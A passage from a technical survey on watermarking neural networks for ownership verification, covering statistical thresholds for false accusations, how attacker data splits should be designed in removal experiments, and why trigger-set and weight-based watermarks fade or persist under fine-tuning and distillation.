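Recovery can also increase the owner's risk of making a false accusation. If an owner retrains a suspect network on the original data, as Ngo and colleagues propose, and checks the trigger set after each of 30 epochs, an innocent network has 30 chances to pass by luck. This can multiply the risk by up to 30. Ngo and colleagues argue that only a previously marked network would regain a high score. They present this as an intuition, which could be tested by retraining unmarked models in the same way.

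### Deriving the threshold

The threshold follows from the false-positive rate the owner will tolerate, which is the probability of declaring the watermark present in a network that never had it. If the owner draws labels for 100 triggers at random from ten classes, an unrelated network matches each label with probability 1/10.

This holds even if the network has strong habits, as Poursiami and colleagues point out. A network that answers "frog" to every abstract image will still match only a tenth of the labels on average, because on average only a tenth of them are "frog". The randomness comes from the owner's draw, so the suspect network's behaviour doesn't matter as long as it is independent of the key. Since the owner drew each label separately, the matches are also independent of one another. The probability of at least $m$ matches is therefore the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

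$$P(M \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{K} \binom{K}{j} p^j (1-p)^{K-j}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of matches, $K$ is the number of triggers, $p$ is the chance of a match on each, and $\binom{K}{j}$ counts the ways to choose which $j$ triggers match. With $K = 100$ and $p = 0.1$, an unmarked model gets ten matches on average. The probability that it gets 27 or more is about 1.2 in a million, and the probability that it gets 28 or more is 0.35 in a million. An owner who tolerates one false positive in a million must therefore require at least 28 matches.

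The same reasoning applies to bits in the weights. If the entries of the secret matrix $X$ come from a normal distribution centred on zero, then for any fixed set of weights that is not all zeros, each projected sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, so each bit matches with probability 1/2. Of 256 bits, 128 match on average, but the owner needs 167 for a false-positive rate below one in a million. The watermark therefore still counts as present with up to 89 wrong bits, a bit error rate of 34.8%. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) uses this formula for bits decoded from the output of image generators, and also calculates how accurate those bits must be for the owner to rarely miss a marked model.

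| Watermark | Matches expected by chance | Matches needed at 5% | Matches needed at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 triggers, 10 classes | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| 100 triggers, 100 classes | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 100 triggers, 1,000 classes | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 256 bits | 128 | 142 | 167 |

Lukas and colleagues set their thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate. This works for comparing attacks, but an owner who scanned a thousand unrelated networks would accuse about 50 of them. They also approximated the distribution of scores with a normal curve, which works poorly when matches are very rare. For randomly labelled triggers on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, their threshold was 0.66%. With 100 triggers, one match is enough to exceed that, and an unmarked model gets at least one match 9.5% of the time.

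Poursiami and colleagues checked the exact formula with 36,000 trials on each of four datasets, querying unmarked models and models marked with a different key. At a nominal rate of 0.1%, the formula predicted between 10 and 28 false positives per dataset, and they observed between 5 and 24. The predictions are below 36 (0.1% of 36,000) because matches come in whole numbers, so the nearest permissible threshold is slightly stricter than the owner asked for.

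### How much damage a watermark can take

By this measure, the trigger sets that Adi and colleagues damaged by moving networks to a new task were far from removed. The score of 72% came from a network with ten classes, and the probability that an unrelated network would match 72 or more of 100 random labels is about $3 \times 10^{-49}$. The score of 24% came from a network with 1,000 original classes, for which the probability of 24 or more matches is about $7 \times 10^{-50}$. The 24% score is therefore slightly stronger statistical evidence than the 72% score. Because the labels were random, these probabilities hold however retraining distorted the network's answers, provided that the retraining did not use the key.

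Adi and colleagues' own formal definition is much stricter. Their verification procedure accepts a network only if it returns the assigned label for all but a small share of the triggers, equal to the error they allow on the ordinary task. With a tolerance of 10%, both networks would fail. A watermark can fail this rule because it is no longer nearly intact and still pass the binomial threshold, which tests only whether chance could explain what is left. A paper that reports only "removed" or "survived" needs to state which rule it used.

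An intact watermark scores so far above chance that an owner can still verify it after many triggers fail. *DAWN* (2019) reports that with 256 classes and 70 triggers, an owner can tolerate errors on 80% of the triggers and still keep the probability of passing by chance below $2^{-64}$, or about one in $10^{19}$.

Watermarks made of bits leave less room for error, since about half the bits match by chance. Nagai and colleagues attacked their 256-bit watermark by embedding new bits in the same layer with a different key. Embedding 256 new bits left 30.9% of the old bits wrong and 177 correct, still enough to detect the watermark at a false-positive rate of one in a million. After 512 new bits, 41.0% were wrong and 151 correct, which is enough at a false-positive rate of 5% but not at one in a million. After 1,024 new bits, 51.1% were wrong, so no threshold could have distinguished the watermark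 from chance.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The binomial formula requires independent random labels or bits, which many watermarks don't have. A common design gives every trigger the same label. Suppose an unmarked model classifies all noisy images as "frog", and the owner has assigned one randomly chosen label to 100 noisy images. The model scores 100% if that label is "frog", which has probability 1/10, and zero otherwise. The average is still 10%, as in the formula, but the probability of reaching 28 matches is now one in ten instead of less than one in a million.

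Lukas and colleagues measured thresholds on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and found that they varied widely with the design of the triggers. For triggers with random labels, the 5% threshold was 15.0%, almost exactly what the formula predicts. For noisy images that all shared one label, it was 48.7%. For pictures of cats with a white square in one corner, all labelled "dog", it was only 7.2%, lower than expected, presumably because unmarked networks still recognised most of the cats. A score of 40% would therefore be strong evidence of survival for the randomly labelled triggers and the cat pictures, but would not count as survival for the noisy images.

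To compare such different watermarks in one graph, Lukas and colleagues rescale each score so that its threshold becomes 0.5 and a perfect score remains 1. A raw score of 72% becomes 0.84 for the randomly labelled triggers and 0.73 for the noisy images.

Some papers apply the formula to shared labels anyway. *DeepTracer* builds its triggers by joining images from four classes and gives them all a single target label. For a ten-class network, it takes the chance of a match to be 1/10 and finds a negligible risk of a false claim with 2,000 images and a threshold of 20%. But an unmarked network that happened to assign the target label to a quarter of such composite images would pass almost every time. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) calls the proof of ownership "inconclusive at best" when unmarked networks score high.

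A threshold measured for one design does not apply to another, either. *ChainMarks* (2025) bases its threshold on how many matches guessed trigger sets got on a CIFAR-10 network, and requires 14 matches out of 100 for a false-positive rate of one in ten million. If the trigger labels were instead independent and random, an unrelated network would get 14 or more matches about 12% of the time.

Correlated bits cause the same problem as shared labels. If 256 bits come in 16 blocks of 16, and the bits in each block always flip together, the owner is effectively tossing 16 coins. An unmarked model then needs 11 matching blocks to reach 167 matching bits, which happens about 10% of the time. A random matrix $X$ rules this out, but many newer methods read the bits with a trained decoder network, which may favour certain bit patterns regardless of the model.

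Chistyakova and Pautov's watermark uses such a decoder to read 32 bits for each secret image. They use unrelated models to estimate how often bits match by chance, rather than assuming that half do. These models include copies of the original network that were fine-tuned or pruned (had small weights deleted) but never carried the watermark. The estimate corrects the average match rate, but their formula for the number of wrong bits still treats the bits as independent.

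The owner can also drop the formula and read the threshold directly from the scores of unmarked models. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which is about networks that control robots, takes the score that only a chosen share $\delta$ of the unmarked scores exceed. It then allows for the limited number of scores. With $N$ independent scores, the true false-positive rate is at most $\delta + \varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \beta$, where

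$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

For 200 scores and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 9.6 percentage points. Reducing it to one point requires about 18,400 scores. The scores in that paper also come from repeated queries to two reference models, so they provide little evidence of how a third unmarked model would behave.

Training many unmarked models takes a lot of compute, which limits how low a false-positive rate this approach can establish. If 30 independently trained models all stay below the threshold, the true false-positive rate could still be close to 10%. Testing each model with 100 keys, as Lukas and colleagues did, yields 3,000 scores, but they still come from only 30 models. No practical number of models can confirm a rate of one in a million, so an owner who wants to claim such a rate has to choose random labels or a random matrix before embedding the watermark.

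## Giving the attacker as much fresh data as the owner

Even with a fixed threshold, the result depends on which images the attacker trains on. Some experimenters give the attacker the owner's training set, some use images from the test set, and some divide the training set before the owner starts training. A matched split divides one dataset into two disjoint halves, one for the owner and one for the attacker. The table compares the usual designs, using CIFAR-10 as the example, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

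| Attacker's data | Number of images | New to the network? | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's training set again | up to 50,000 | No | The data leaked with the weights or were public |
| Half of the test set | 5,000 | Yes | A thief with a small collection for the same task |
| A held-out third of the training set | about 16,700 | Yes | A thief with half as much data as the owner |
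| A different dataset | 5,000 for STL-10 | Yes | Someone adapting the network to another task |
| A matched split | 25,000 | Yes | A rival with as much data as the owner |

### Reusing the owner's images

The two best-known early papers did not use fresh data in their same-task tests. Uchida and colleagues trained and then retrained on CIFAR-10, and they do not describe splitting the images between owner and attacker. Adi and colleagues gave the attacker as many training examples as the owner, but an owner who trains on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images leaves only the 10,000 test images unused. The attacker in their 2018 experiment therefore almost certainly had the same images as the owner.

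Fine-tuning on the owner's training images is a mild attack, because images the network has already learned produce small gradients. The network makes more mistakes on fresh images, and each mistake produces a large gradient. With 86% test accuracy, it misclassifies about 3,500 out of 25,000 fresh images. Ngo and colleagues found that training on the owner's images can even revive a damaged watermark. Reusing those images is still a realistic test for networks trained on public datasets, because a thief can download the same files.

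AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking by Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key*, varied how many of the owner's images the attacker had. In their scheme, the owner trains the network on ordinary images and on copies with some pixel values inverted according to a secret key. To check a suspect network, the owner measures how often it gives the same answer to both versions of a test image. The attacker retrained the network for 30 epochs while embedding a rival key. The results below are percentages for keys applied to blocks of four by four pixels.

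| Attacker's images | Test accuracy | Agreement with the owner's key | Agreement with the rival key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the attack) | 92.99 | 94.20 | – |
| 100 | 91.79 | 93.46 | 16.50 |
| 500 | 87.50 | 89.90 | 23.14 |
| 5,000 | 82.62 | 71.24 | 69.15 |

The attacker did more damage to the watermark with more images, but also embedded the rival key more successfully, and that key may have caused much of the damage. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of data.

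### Test images and smaller shares

Taking the attacker's images from the test set guarantees that they are fresh and leaves the owner's training set whole. *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2021) used half of the test images for 30 epochs of fine-tuning and the other half to measure accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 network had been trained to assign 100 pictures of apples to an added eleventh class. After the attack, the network still assigned all 100 to that class, and its test accuracy had risen from 89.22% to 89.36%.

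The attacker had a tenth as many images as the owner. If the batches again held 128 images, 30 epochs came to about 1,200 updates, compared with about 39,000 in the original training. The attack also left the eleventh output in place, although a thief who wanted a ten-class network could have deleted it. Halving the test set to 5,000 images also made the accuracy estimate less precise. At an accuracy near 89%, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, so a change of 0.14 points is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

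On an easy task, even a test set can give the attacker too much data. In *Neural Network Laundering* (2020), Aiken, Kim and Woo criticise an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues in which the attacker had the entire MNIST test set, because those 10,000 images are enough to train a digit classifier from scratch and easily reach 90% accuracy. They therefore tried their own attack, which looks for the backdoor and prunes the neurons behind it, with as little as one image per class. With the smallest datasets, the attack sometimes failed to bring the watermark score below the threshold, and test accuracy fell the most with one image per class.

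For attacks that modify the stolen weights, Lukas and colleagues give the owner two-thirds of the training set and the attacker the remaining third. They limit the attacker's labelled data because someone with plenty of it would not need to steal a network. A third may already be plenty, since *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) reports hardly any loss of test accuracy when the attacker removes watermarks with 40% of the training data. Watermarks that used unrelated pictures as triggers were harder to remove than the others.

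### Images from another dataset

A different dataset also guarantees fresh images, but it changes the task and often the amount of data. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on STL-10, which gave the attacker a tenth as many labelled images as the owner, and an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, which gave the attacker about a twenty-sixth as many.

In Uchida and colleagues' run from Caltech-101 to CIFAR-10, the attacker had more than 16 times as many images as the owner (50,000 versus 3,030). The watermark survived this test, one of the earliest retraining tests with entirely fresh data.

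A test like this suits an owner who worries about customers adapting the network, but it does not replace a test on the original task. If the watermark weakens, the cause could be the unfamiliar images, the new classes or the replaced output layer. A matched split keeps the task and the type of image constant, so the only difference is that the attacker's images are new.

### Making a matched split

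In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues split the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets in half, giving one half to the owner and the other to the attacker. They withheld the true labels of the attacker's half, so the attacker had to label those images with the watermarked network.

The halves must be disjoint because the network has already learned any image they share. Two halves drawn independently from 50,000 images would share 12,500 on average, so the experimenter has to split the dataset once rather than sample it twice. If the triggers are training images stamped with a text, the unstamped originals belong in the owner's half too. Otherwise the attacker would train on nearly the same pictures with their correct labels, an advantage that an outsider would not have. The test set stays out of both halves,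 and any images the attacker needs for choosing a learning rate should come from the attacker's half.

The halves should also contain the classes in the same proportions. Suppose the owner has labeled every trigger "frog". If the attacker's half contains unusually many frogs, retraining makes the network more likely to answer "frog", and the watermark score can stay high for reasons unrelated to the watermark. Too few frogs has the opposite effect. A random split is usually good enough for CIFAR-10, where each half gets 2,500 images of each class, give or take about 34. For CIFAR-100, each half gets 250 images of each class, give or take about 11. This variation is proportionally larger, so splitting each class separately is safer.

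The triggers unbalance the owner's training set even when the original data has equal classes, because they all add to one class. Shafieinejad and colleagues describe an owner who stamps a tenth of the training images and assigns them all to class 2, which then accounts for about a fifth of the training examples. A network that is not very accurate will lean towards class 2 in general. If an attacker uses it to label new images and trains a copy on them, the copy picks up this bias and may label more of the triggers as class 2. True labels from a balanced half of the data would counteract the bias.

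The main drawback of a matched split is that the owner's network learns from only half the data. In the REFIT experiments, networks trained from scratch on half of the labelled images were about two percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and five on CIFAR-100, than the watermarked networks trained on all of them. An owner can embed the same watermark in a network trained on all the data and release that one, but the test result will still be for the less accurate network.

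This can make the watermark look more durable than it would be in the product. Shafieinejad and colleagues found that their attacks removed more of the watermark when the marked network was more accurate. They attribute this to the attacker's labels, which come from the marked network and carry its errors. That explanation covers only attackers who use such labels, and it is unclear whether the same holds for fine-tuning on true labels.

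### Why equal size is a conservative assumption

In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues call it a "conservative assumption" that the attacker has as much data as the owner. Most thieves would have less, and their images would come from other sources, with less reliable labels. A watermark that survives fine-tuning on an equal share of the data has therefore withstood an attacker with more and better data than most.

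The assumption is conservative only for claims of survival, though. Equal data makes the watermark easier to remove, so a successful removal does not show that a thief with a few hundred images could also remove it. The experimenter can check this by repeating the attack with smaller parts of the attacker's half, as Chen and colleagues did with parts of the owner's training set.

An attacker with as much data as the owner may have little reason to steal the network. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the new watermark lowered the CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. The owner's and attacker's halves of the data are interchangeable, so an attacker who trained a new network on their own half could expect about 89.3%, which is better than the watermarked network. An attacker without true labels could instead train a new network on the stolen one's answers. Lukas and colleagues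 found that this took about 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to succeed, fewer than the 25,000 in each half. If the attacker started with a network already trained on other pictures, 5,000 were enough.

An attacker with as much data as the owner could still gain from stealing the model, because the stolen weights were trained on the owner's images and retraining adds the attacker's own. To measure that gain, the experimenter needs to train a network from scratch on the attacker's half of the data and compare its accuracy with that of the retrained copy.

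### A matched split in practice

Bansal and colleagues gave half of the training data to the owner, who trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with SGD. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. The attacker received the other half with its true labels and retrained the network with Adam for 50 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.001.

They compared two watermarks that use the same kind of trigger: ordinary images stamped with text and all assigned one label. The baseline, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2018, simply trains the network on the triggers. For the new watermark, the owner also adds random noise to the weights during this training, so that the network learns to return the assigned label even if its weights shift. The noise also makes it possible to guarantee mathematically that the watermark survives small changes to the weights. Embedding began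 only after the fifth epoch, to preserve test accuracy.

The owner can check the new watermark in two ways. The black-box check measures the suspect network's ordinary trigger-set accuracy. For the white-box check, the owner makes many copies of the network's weights, adds fresh noise to each copy and takes the median trigger-set accuracy across the copies. The table gives the scores, in per cent, after 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

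| Dataset | Learning rate | Baseline | New watermark, black-box | New watermark, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 45.31 | 59.38 | 100 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 50.00 | 54.70 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 17.20 | 9.40 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 14.06 | 10.94 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0001 | 18.75 | 23.44 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the new watermark is "much more robust" to fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 than the baseline, but they base this entirely on the white-box score. The new watermark ended below the baseline on the black-box check at both learning rates. An owner who could only send queries to a thief's website would have found almost no sign of it after either attack.

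The black-box scores do not show that the new watermark is weaker, either. Every score in the first two columns is a multiple of 1/64, up to rounding, so the scores probably come from 64 triggers. If so, at the lower learning rate on CIFAR-10, the baseline kept 11 matches and the new watermark kept 6. Bansal and colleagues warn that the scores sometimes fluctuated significantly during retraining, so a gap of five matches at the last epoch is weak evidence about which watermark is stronger.

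The white-box score of 100% is also hard to interpret without a control. All of the triggers share one label, and heavy noise could push even an unmarked network towards giving that label to every image. Testing unmarked models with the same noise would show how often this happens. The table compares the baseline's black-box score with a white-box score, so testing the baseline with the same noise would make the comparison fairer.

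The appendix plots the scores after each epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the baseline watermark disappeared in fewer than ten epochs, while the white-box watermark remained detectable for all 50. On MNIST, the new watermark scored slightly higher than the baseline on both checks throughout, and about half of the triggers still worked at the end.

CIFAR-100 had the worst result. The white-box score was still perfect at a learning rate of 0.0001, but at 0.001 both watermarks scored 0% on every check. The higher rate alone does not explain this, because the white-box score on CIFAR-10 stayed at 100% at that rate. The error rate on fresh images may partly explain it. Before the attack, the network with the new watermark misclassified 0.6% of test images on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and about 33% on CIFAR-100, so the attacker's images required far larger corrections on CIFAR-100.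 At the higher learning rate, the black-box scores also drop from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and the networks also differed in their number of classes.

### True labels and borrowed labels

Bansal and colleagues repeated the attack with the same images but without their true labels. The attacker again started from the stolen weights but used the stolen network's own answers as labels. They call this distillation, though elsewhere the term often means training a new network on another's answers. The labels were either hard, giving only the most probable class for each image, or soft, giving the probabilities of all classes. These are the scores after 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, in per cent.

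| Dataset | Labels | Baseline | New watermark, black-box | New watermark, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hard | 42.19 | 50.00 | 100 |
| MNIST | Soft | 96.88 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 29.69 | 81.25 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 81.25 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard | 7.81 | 12.50 | 5.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft | 96.88 | 96.88 | 98.44 |

On CIFAR-10, with the same images, learning rate and number of epochs, the new watermark's black-box score ended at 10.94% with true labels, 81.25% with hard labels and 100% with soft labels. The baseline's scores followed the same order. The order differed on MNIST, where hard labels did slightly more damage than true labels. On CIFAR-10, the new watermark was clearly more durable than the baseline by the black-box check only when the attacker lacked true labels.

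The training error explains most of this. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's class scores is

$$g = p - t,$$

where $p$ lists the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes and $t$ lists the target values. Suppose the stolen network looks at a picture of a dog and assigns 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog". With the true label, the target is 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", so the gradient is 0.7 and −0.7, a strong push to change the answer. With a hard label, the target is 1 for "cat", and the gradient of −0.3 and 0.3 reinforces the mistake. With soft labels the target equals the network's own output, and the gradient is zero. Soft-label training therefore starts with almost no push on the weights, and later it mainly pulls the network back to its original answers.

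For this reason, Lukas and colleagues use true labels for FTLL and FTAL, which keep the existing output layer. They use the stolen network's labels for RTLL and RTAL, where the random output layer's predictions at first differ from those labels. An experimenter who reports "equal data" should therefore also state whether the attacker had the true labels.

An attacker without labelled data can still remove a watermark by using the stolen network's own labels. Shafieinejad and colleagues tested a white-box attacker that did this in two phases. It first retrained the network with a penalty that pulls its weights towards zero, until the trigger-set accuracy was low, and then fine-tuned it without the penalty to recover test accuracy. They report that this removed all three kinds of trigger-set watermark they tried, and that with enough time the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most one percentage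 point.

Bansal and colleagues could not fully reproduce that result. When they added a weight penalty to hard-label distillation, at a learning rate of 0.1, the baseline fell to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on CIFAR-100 but kept 40.63% on MNIST. The new watermark's black-box scores were 27%, 0% and 32.81%. Its white-box score was 0% on all three datasets, so the attack destroyed the signal that had withstood most of the other attacks. Both experiments used the same matched split, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that differences in the network design or the penalty might explain why the results differed.

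### The same split with a time limit

In a further test, Bansal and colleagues kept the matched split but gave the attacker one hour, about the time needed to train the network from scratch. With more time, they argue, the attacker would do better to train a new one. They ran 11 attacks with the software and default settings of Lukas and colleagues, extending the training to 100 epochs. An attack removed a watermark if its score fell below 30% while test accuracy stayed above 82%. The four fine-tuning attacks had these results:

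| Attack | Black-box score | Time to remove | White-box score | Time to remove | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTAL | 15% | 99 seconds | 96% | not removed | +4.01 points |
| FTLL | 62% | not removed | 0% | 813 seconds | +2.24 points |
| RTAL | 56% | not removed | 0% | 34 seconds | +1.22 points |
| RTLL | 100% | not removed | 0% | 32 seconds | +0.33 points |

No attack defeated both checks within the hour, which is reassuring for an owner who can obtain the suspect network's weights and run both. An owner limited to sending queries can run only the black-box check, which FTAL defeated in under two minutes. The results also reverse the order of strength from the main experiment. RTLL, which changes only the output layer, erased the white-box watermark in half a minute and left every trigger working.

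All four attacks made the network more accurate. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the additional training data, which the owner's network had never used. The gains were larger for FTAL and FTLL, which use true labels as Lukas and colleagues describe them. If the network began at about 86% accuracy, FTAL brought it to roughly 90%. A network trained from scratch on the attacker's half would reach about 89%, so stealing the network gained the attacker perhaps one percentage point of accuracy and saved time.

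### What equal data leaves unequal

An attacker with as much data as the owner may still use less computation. In the main experiment, the attacker trained for half as many epochs as the owner. Lukas and colleagues call an attack fast if it takes less than a quarter of the time needed to train a network from scratch, and slow if it takes more than three-quarters. In Shafieinejad and colleagues' experiments, the owner spent 112 to 178 minutes training the marked CIFAR-10 networks. The white-box attack took 20 to 33 minutes to match the accuracy of a copy trained from scratch on the stolen network's answers, but it took 123 to 190 minutes to reach its best accuracy, by which point stealing the network had saved the attacker little or no computation.

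Watermarking papers also usually develop the owner's method carefully but often give the attacker a default learning rate and a fixed number of epochs. Lukas and colleagues try several settings for each watermark and each attack and assume that both sides know the outcome of every combination. The owner picks the setting whose worst outcome is least harmful, and the attacker picks the setting that works best against it. This prevents a watermark from passing because of a badly tuned attack, though it gives the attacker knowledge that a real thief would lack.

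Experimenters can accidentally give the attacker knowledge that only the owner would have. Shafieinejad and colleagues' white-box attack used trigger-set accuracy, which an attacker without the trigger set cannot measure, to decide when to stop. They propose that the attacker could instead train a small classifier to recognise watermarked networks. They trained one on 294 watermarked and unwatermarked MNIST networks, and it correctly classified another 33. But the attacker would have to train hundreds of accurate networks for the same task.

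Knowing the watermarking method can help an attacker more than having extra images. Lukas and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's design and the watermarking method, but not the key or the owner's settings. None of their fine-tuning attacks removed Uchida and colleagues' watermark with a third of the training data. That watermark stores its bits in the average of a layer's filters, so Lukas and colleagues designed an attack that shifts every filter in the layer away from this average, adds a little noise and fine-tunes the network to recover its accuracy. With the same data, this attack removed the watermark on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

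## Why a watermark fades or persists during retraining

Retraining changes the weights to reduce errors on the main task, so any damage to the watermark is a side effect. The damage depends on the direction the weights move as well as the distance.

### Forgetting

A network that learns one task and then trains on another usually gets worse at the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known of it in small networks since 1989. Chen and colleagues based their attack on the idea that a network can forget a trigger set in the same way. The network learned to return the assigned labels for the trigger images, but the attacker trains it on other images, which don't reinforce those labels.

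While the owner is embedding the watermark, the batches contain trigger images. If an update makes the network less certain of a trigger label, the error on that image grows, its gradient grows too, and the next updates push the label back. During the attack, nothing corrects the drift. For a small step at learning rate $\eta$, the error on the trigger set changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{trigger}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{trigger}} \cdot g_{\text{attack}},$$

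where $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is the gradient of the trigger error and $g_{\text{attack}}$ is the gradient that the attacker follows. The trigger error falls only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. If the triggers are cats labelled "dog", the attacker's correctly labelled cats pull the other way. If the triggers are abstract swirls, the two gradients may have little to do with each other. The owner has usually trained the trigger error almost to zero, though, so it has little room to fall, and a large enough move in most directions will raise it.

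Trigger-set accuracy can stay the same for a while as a watermark fades. Suppose the network gives a trigger image of a swirl a score of 9 for its assigned label, "automobile", and 3 for the runner-up, "ship". Retraining can shrink the gap from 6 to 1 without changing the predicted label, and a little more retraining then changes it to "ship".

Ordinary images suffer from forgetting too, as Chen and colleagues point out, which is why an attacker with few images loses test accuracy. To limit the loss, they add a penalty called elastic weight consolidation, which other researchers had designed to prevent forgetting:

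$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ in the stolen network, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the network's ordinary answers depend on that weight. The attacker hopes that the watermark depends mainly on weights with small $F_i$, which can still change.

*OpenMarkX* (2025) tested how different retraining data affects a watermark. The watermark made the language model LLaMA3-8B favour words from a secret "green" list, so that a detector could recognise its text. Fine-tuning on ordinary text, which mixes green words with others, made the watermark almost undetectable. Fine-tuning on text rich in green words preserved it, while text that avoided green words caused a large drop in detectability. The content of the data therefore matters as well as the amount of retraining, and an attacker's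 data will rarely happen to preserve the watermark.

### Why a sum over many weights is hard to flip

The attacker's data doesn't reinforce a watermark in the weights either, but the watermark's bits can survive large weight changes that aren't aimed at them. In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, each bit is the sign of a weighted sum over 576 averaged weights. If retraining changes those weights by $\delta$, the sum for bit $j$ changes by $\sum_i X_{ji}\delta_i$. Some of these terms are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel.

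The length of a change is $\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Because the entries of $X$ come from a standard normal distribution, a change unrelated to $X$ shifts each sum by a random amount with standard deviation $\|\delta\|$. The embedding loss reported in 2017 corresponds to a typical distance of 7.65 between a sum and zero. If every bit had exactly this margin, a random change of length 2.9 would flip about one of the 256 bits, and one of length 20 would flip the 90 bits needed to defeat a one-in-a-million threshold. Someone who knew the secret row for a bit could flip that bit with a change of length 7.65/24, or 0.32, because the row has a length of about $\sqrt{576} = 24$ and the change could be chosen so that every term shifts the sum in the same direction.

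Averaging the filters also helps protect the watermark. If retraining moves each of the layer's 64 filters the same distance but in unrelated directions, their average moves only an eighth of that distance.

Uchida and colleagues also tried a key that stored each bit in a single averaged weight. That key left an embedding loss of 0.124, equivalent to a margin of about 2, and produced a conspicuous cluster of weights near that value. The random key reached its much larger margin without visibly changing the distribution of the weights. Setting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero flipped no bits, and setting 80% to zero flipped two. Weight decay alone cannot flip a bit, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor shrinks every sum without changing its sign.

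Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem based on this geometry in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. In their scheme, the owner adds a small random number to each of $n$ weights and keeps these numbers as the key. To check a suspect network, the owner subtracts the original weights, multiplies each difference by the matching number in the key and adds up the products. Embedding the watermark moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, whereas an attacker without the key must move them by at least a distance proportional to $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ to remove it. The ratio of these distances grows nearly as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so larger networks give the owner a greater advantage.

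The scheme was tested on two language models, with the watermark placed in last-layer numbers, one for each word or word fragment the model can produce. The strongest attack tested reduced the detection rate to 50% only after text quality had fallen to zero on a 100-point scale.

The theorem assumes that the attacker's best guess about the original weights is a normal distribution centred on the marked ones, which means the attacker does not know in which direction the original weights lie. Fresh data could undermine this assumption, because the gradient on good text may point partly towards the original weights. Knowledge of the method can undermine a similar assumption for the 2017 scheme. The attack by Lukas and colleagues that shifts every filter away from the average does not need $X$, because the average gives the direction of the shift.

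An owner can also look for properties of the weights that retraining hardly changes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*. When a filter of three by three weights slides across a completely uniform image, all nine weights multiply the same value. They therefore have the same gradient, and each update adds the same number to all of them, so the differences between them never change. Tang and colleagues prove this in terms of frequencies, and show that certain frequency components stay almost constant when the input varies only slowly across the image. They attach an extra module of 256 filters to the network, blur the module's input so that it varies slowly, and use those components as the watermark.

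After fine-tuning two kinds of CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, Tang and colleagues still detected 100% of the components. The proof covers gradient updates but not an attacker who overwrites the module. To discourage overwriting, they train the network to misclassify images when someone disturbs the module's weights. Disturbing them reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 72.3%, but the training had already lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with an unmarked network.

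### A guarantee for small changes to the weights

Trigger labels depend on the weights in a far more complicated way than a sum does, so there is no simple margin to calculate. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by checking many slightly different networks instead of one.

The function $f(\theta)$ gives the trigger-set accuracy of a network with weights $\theta$. As in the white-box check described earlier, the watermark score is the median of $f(\theta + G)$ over many noisy copies of the network, where $G$ adds independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight.

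Let $h_p(\theta)$ be the accuracy at percentile $p$ among the copies, so that the median is $h_{50\%}(\theta)$. For every change $\delta$ shorter than $\epsilon$, whatever its direction,

$$h_{50\%}(\theta + \delta) \;\ge\; h_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(\theta).$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The owner cannot know the left side, the score after the attack, in advance, but can measure the right side, which is a lower percentile of the scores before the attack.

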